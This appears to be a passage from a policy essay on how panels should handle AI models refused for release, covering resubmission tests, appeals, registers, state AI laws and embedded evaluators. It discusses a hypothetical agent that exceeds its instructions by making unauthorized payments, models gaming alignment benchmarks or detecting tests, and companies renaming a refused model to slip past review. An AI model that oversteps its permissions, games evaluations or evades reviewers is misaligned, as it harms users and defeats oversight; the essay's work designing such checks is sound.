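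In a similar case, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that rated the catastrophic risk from AI models automating research as very low, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR later published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on the differences between them. It was not deciding on a release, but readers could see what it had first objected to and what changed.

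For some objections, no one can specify a cure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A panel with that worry may only be able to describe the evidence it wants. When a panel can specify a cure, too much detail can show the company how to pass without fixing the fault, so the panel should describe the behavior at issue and keep the test questions to itself.

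Safety cases would make the grounds for a refusal easier to state. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal. If a company's argument for release consisted of separate claims, a panel could name the one that failed, and the company could later show how it had addressed the failure.

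The register would hold these refusals, along with any successful appeal or later approval. The panel should write the entries, since the team that wants the release has a reason to leave things out. Outside evaluators, government testers and other companies asked to distribute the model would receive the entries and the panel's reasons. Seeing the reasons would make them less likely to copy a mistaken refusal.

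### Deciding whether anything has changed

The company will usually think it has changed enough, but an outside assessor may disagree even with the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

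For Harbor, the assessor would ask whether the company had changed anything that affects unauthorized actions, and then run a small sample of new tasks. If the fault still occurs in 6% of tasks, a sample of 50 has a 95% chance of revealing it. The assessor doesn't need to judge the company's motives, a task English councils found difficult.

A company that thinks the refusal was wrong from the start should also have one appeal, on the original evidence, to people who did not take part in the first decision. Without an appeal, it would have to pretend that the model had changed to get the decision reconsidered. The assessor also needs a deadline. If the assessor misses it, the proposal should go to a full hearing, so that delay alone can neither block nor approve a deployment.

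The similarity test has to apply if Harbor returns under a new name, after light retraining, as a smaller model trained on its outputs, or with fewer customers. Reviewers could sensibly start by presuming that anything built from the refused model or its base model is similar until tests show that the fault is gone. But most of a company's models may share an ancestor, so one refusal could burden a whole product line. The presumption should therefore end for a branch of the model family once a model in that branch passes new tests for the fault.

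The comparison has to include the software around the model, known as a harness. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An unchanged model with new tools may be more dangerous than the system the panel refused. A new harness may also fix the fault, for example by blocking payments that the user has not confirmed. Solaiman added that assessing a complete agent is still expensive, so companies and assessors will be tempted to test the model alone.

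When a company expands a pilot in steps, the panel should keep a running total of the risk from every product that shares the fault, leaving out unrelated products. For example, the company might ask to offer Harbor to 500 firms, then to 5,000, and only then to switch on payments. The panel should update the total at each step.

### Evidence and argument at the second hearing

Testing makes the error-budget idea easy to apply to AI, because a panel can calculate how many tests a model must pass. For example, the panel could allow no failures and halve the accepted chance of wrongly passing a model each time it returns for review, starting from 5%.

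| Hearing | New tasks without a failure | Chance that a model at the 2% limit passes | Chance that a model with a 0.1% fault rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 149 | 4.9% | 86% |
| Second | 183 | 2.5% | 83% |
| Third | 217 | 1.2% | 80% |

Each return requires only 34 more tasks, which puts a good model at little disadvantage. As in the earlier calculation, a model at the limit has less than a 10% chance of ever passing. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, so the panel would learn much less from 183 variations on one unpaid invoice than the table suggests.

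The tasks must also be new to the company. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. New tasks may happen to be easier than the old ones, so the panel should also run the refused version of Harbor on them. If it still fails about 6% of the time, the results from the two hearings are comparable.

New questions don't help much if the model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research gives this as one reason outsiders need to see more than the final version of a model. Reviewers should also look at how the model behaved during training and when the company's own staff used it.

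An independent chair should choose the speakers and word the question. Someone should have the job of defending the original refusal, which nobody did at the biosecurity board's second meeting on bird flu. If the company wants the panel to consider a new question, such as whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, the panel should vote on the old question first. An independent chair can still be biased, and many people who know enough to argue the case work for AI companies or hope to.

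### Who can approve a refused model

Under the one-way rule, Harbor's chief executive could cancel an approved release for any reason but could not approve a refused one. The rule should state that only the panel that refused a release, or its appeal body, can reverse the refusal. Otherwise executives could set up a second panel to approve the release, much as a sponsor can look for another ethics board.

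Anthropic's current policy seems to contain half of this rule. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that it gives executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust points at which they can veto big advances in capability. To complete the rule, the policy would also have to prevent anyone from approving what one of them has vetoed.

Executives can get around the rule if they appoint, pay and dismiss the panel. Fixed terms would help, and so would a ban on owning shares in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) already lists such a ban among its requirements for outside evaluators. A panel protected from executives may become too cautious, because people will blame it for a disaster but seldom for a useful product that never appeared. The appeal partly protects against this.

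Standards will change, and often should. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising its safety rules after Astra neared a critical threshold for cybersecurity. The person who led Anthropic's revision argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. If so, keeping them would have been a mistake.

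The panel should still judge a refused model by the old standard unless the company can justify the new one without mentioning that model. If it accepts the new standard, the panel should also apply it to everything else it has refused. It can ask whether the company would have made the change if the model had passed. A clever company can always find a general reason, so the company should publish its justification before the second hearing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to publish material changes to that framework, with reasons, within 30 days. A model could be on the market for most of that time before outsiders learned that its standard had changed.

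Finally, approvals should expire, which would partly offset the advantage that one approval has over several refusals. But if reviewers pass 80% of good models and 10% of bad ones, a renewal that only repeated the first review would remove 20% of the good models along with 90% of the bad ones. Renewals should therefore rely mainly on what happened while people used the model. An end date also has little effect once people have downloaded a model's weights, so a panel should ask for more evidence before approving a release of weights.

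### One release, repaired and renamed

Suppose the company trains Harbor to stop and ask when it is unsure, and adds software that holds every payment until the user confirms it. Five weeks later it submits Harbor 2 with the earlier refusal attached. The assessor finds no failures in 50 new tasks and sends Harbor 2 to a full hearing. At the hearing, the old Harbor fails 11 of 183 further tasks and Harbor 2 fails none.

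The person defending the refusal asks whether users will click "confirm" without reading. Nobody knows, so the panel approves Harbor 2 for 5,000 firms for six months and asks the company to count the payments that users confirm and then try to reverse. The chief executive could still cancel the release. When the company asks to expand the release, the panel will look at that count and the total number of firms.

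Even if Harbor 2 exceeded its instructions in only one task in a thousand, it would have about a one-in-five chance of failing at least once in the sample or the hearing and being turned away. The company could then try again, with 217 tasks at the next hearing.

Suppose the company renames the old model Ledger and presents it as an "invoice assistant" for 500 small firms. The company then rewrites the instructions until Ledger passes all 149 original tasks. Reviewers who didn't know about Harbor would see a modest product with a perfect score.

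Under the ten rules, the company has to declare which model Ledger uses, so Harbor's refusal carries over to Ledger. Ledger still handles payments and exceeds its instructions in 3 of the assessor's 50 new tasks, so the assessor declines to send it to a hearing. Even if Ledger had passed this screening, a model with a 6% fault rate has only about one chance in 80,000 of completing 183 tasks without a failure.

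The chief executive can't approve Ledger either, but proposes a new limit of 8% for invoice tools. That might be reasonable if such tools can do little damage. The company would have to make that case for every invoice tool, and explain why it hadn't thought of this before Ledger failed. Meanwhile, the 2% limit still applies. The rules depend on the company telling the truth about which model it used, so the assessor needs enough access to check.

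### What the law supplies

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. It lists common duties, including risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reports. Some of these duties could support a rule about models resubmitted after a refusal, though none is such a rule itself.

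SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty if they don't (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The framework has to cover how risk assessments and safeguards affect the decision to deploy a model (Mayer Brown, 2025). A developer that put reconsideration rules in its framework would therefore seem to have a legal duty to follow them, at least until it revised the framework.

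The law also requires a report before or at the time of deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. This is a kind of similarity test, but it determines when a developer must report, not whether an old refusal still applies. A model that a developer refuses and never deploys would not trigger the report. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

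New York's amended RAISE Act is similar. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows both laws in its definitions and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027 and, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, requires large developers to submit regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A refused model that staff continue to use might therefore appear in those summaries.

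Illinois goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), starting in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). If a company's framework prohibited executives from overriding a refusal, an auditor could check whether they had done so. But an annual audit might not discover an override until months after the release.

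The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also affects how companies document approvals. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both this code and SB 53. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This is close to an expiring approval, except that the trigger is an event instead of a date.

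OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if, for example, the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. A company could use the same kind of comparison to check whether a new model is too similar to one it refused. The framework includes no such check, and no special procedure for reconsidering a refused model.

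### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators now have some of the access that an independent assessor would need. Six METR employees work at Anthropic with tools similar to those its own risk teams use. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes earlier terms under which Anthropic could have blocked publication of that review, though it made no redactions.

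Redactions can still leave outsiders with little evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

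OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain the limits of their work in public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

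Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

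Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot most relevant to GPT-6.1. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception, one of OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI refused to release a model and later released a successor, Transluce could report on the successor's behavior but not on the refused model's.

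The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings, so it could make that comparison in private. Transluce can also take disagreements about its access or about redactions directly to the committee. An amendment would help the public too if it let evaluators publish the refused model's results on the same tests when a company releases a successor.

The announced terms don't give these evaluators the power to refuse a release. They could still decide whether a fault had been fixed, or keep tests that the company has never seen. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Such support would matter a good deal to evaluators whose access now depends on the companies they evaluate.

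### Objections to binding refusals

Delay can do harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives people who protect computer systems an advantage that may not last. Wrongly refusing a model could waste part of that window. But a second review need not take long. SecureBio finished its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after first getting access to the model. In an emergency, a panel could let selected defenders use a model for a few weeks while the full review continued.

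Competition is a more serious problem, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to argue for looser commitments. OpenAI argues that slowing development so that safety can keep up will require joint action by the leading companies as well as government incentives. This is also a reason to put reconsideration rules into law or a shared agreement. A company acting alone could still adopt the cheaper rules, since writing down the grounds for a refusal and retesting the old model cost very little compared with training a new one.

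Companies also have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic points out that information about its safety work could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details of training. Publishing exactly how a model failed a biological weapons test would be reckless. The register could therefore have a short public entry, with the date, the general fault and whether the company has fixed it, and a full entry for reviewers who agree to confidentiality. OpenAI disclosed its refusal of GPT-6.1 and the general reasons for it, so this level of disclosure seems compatible with running a business.

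A refusal based on a model's behavior can still apply to a new model, even if the two differ internally, because reviewers can run the same kind of test on both. Developers may reply that every new model is different and deserves a fresh start, and training can indeed remove one fault and introduce another. A new model without the old fault should pass quickly. If it has a different fault, the panel should refuse it on that ground and not count the old refusal against it.

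The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers will avoid refusing. A panel that knows its refusal will stay on a model's record for years may say "not yet", ask for more tests, or warn the company privately so that it withdraws. The register would then be empty and give false reassurance. To prevent this, the register could include any planned release that a safety review stops or delays by more than two weeks, and any proposal that a company withdraws after the review begins.

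Companies could respond by starting the formal review only when they were sure of passing. A log of the versions they had already tested would reveal some of this. The log should leave out casual conversations between engineers and reviewers, because people who expect every early doubt to be recorded will stop mentioning their doubts.
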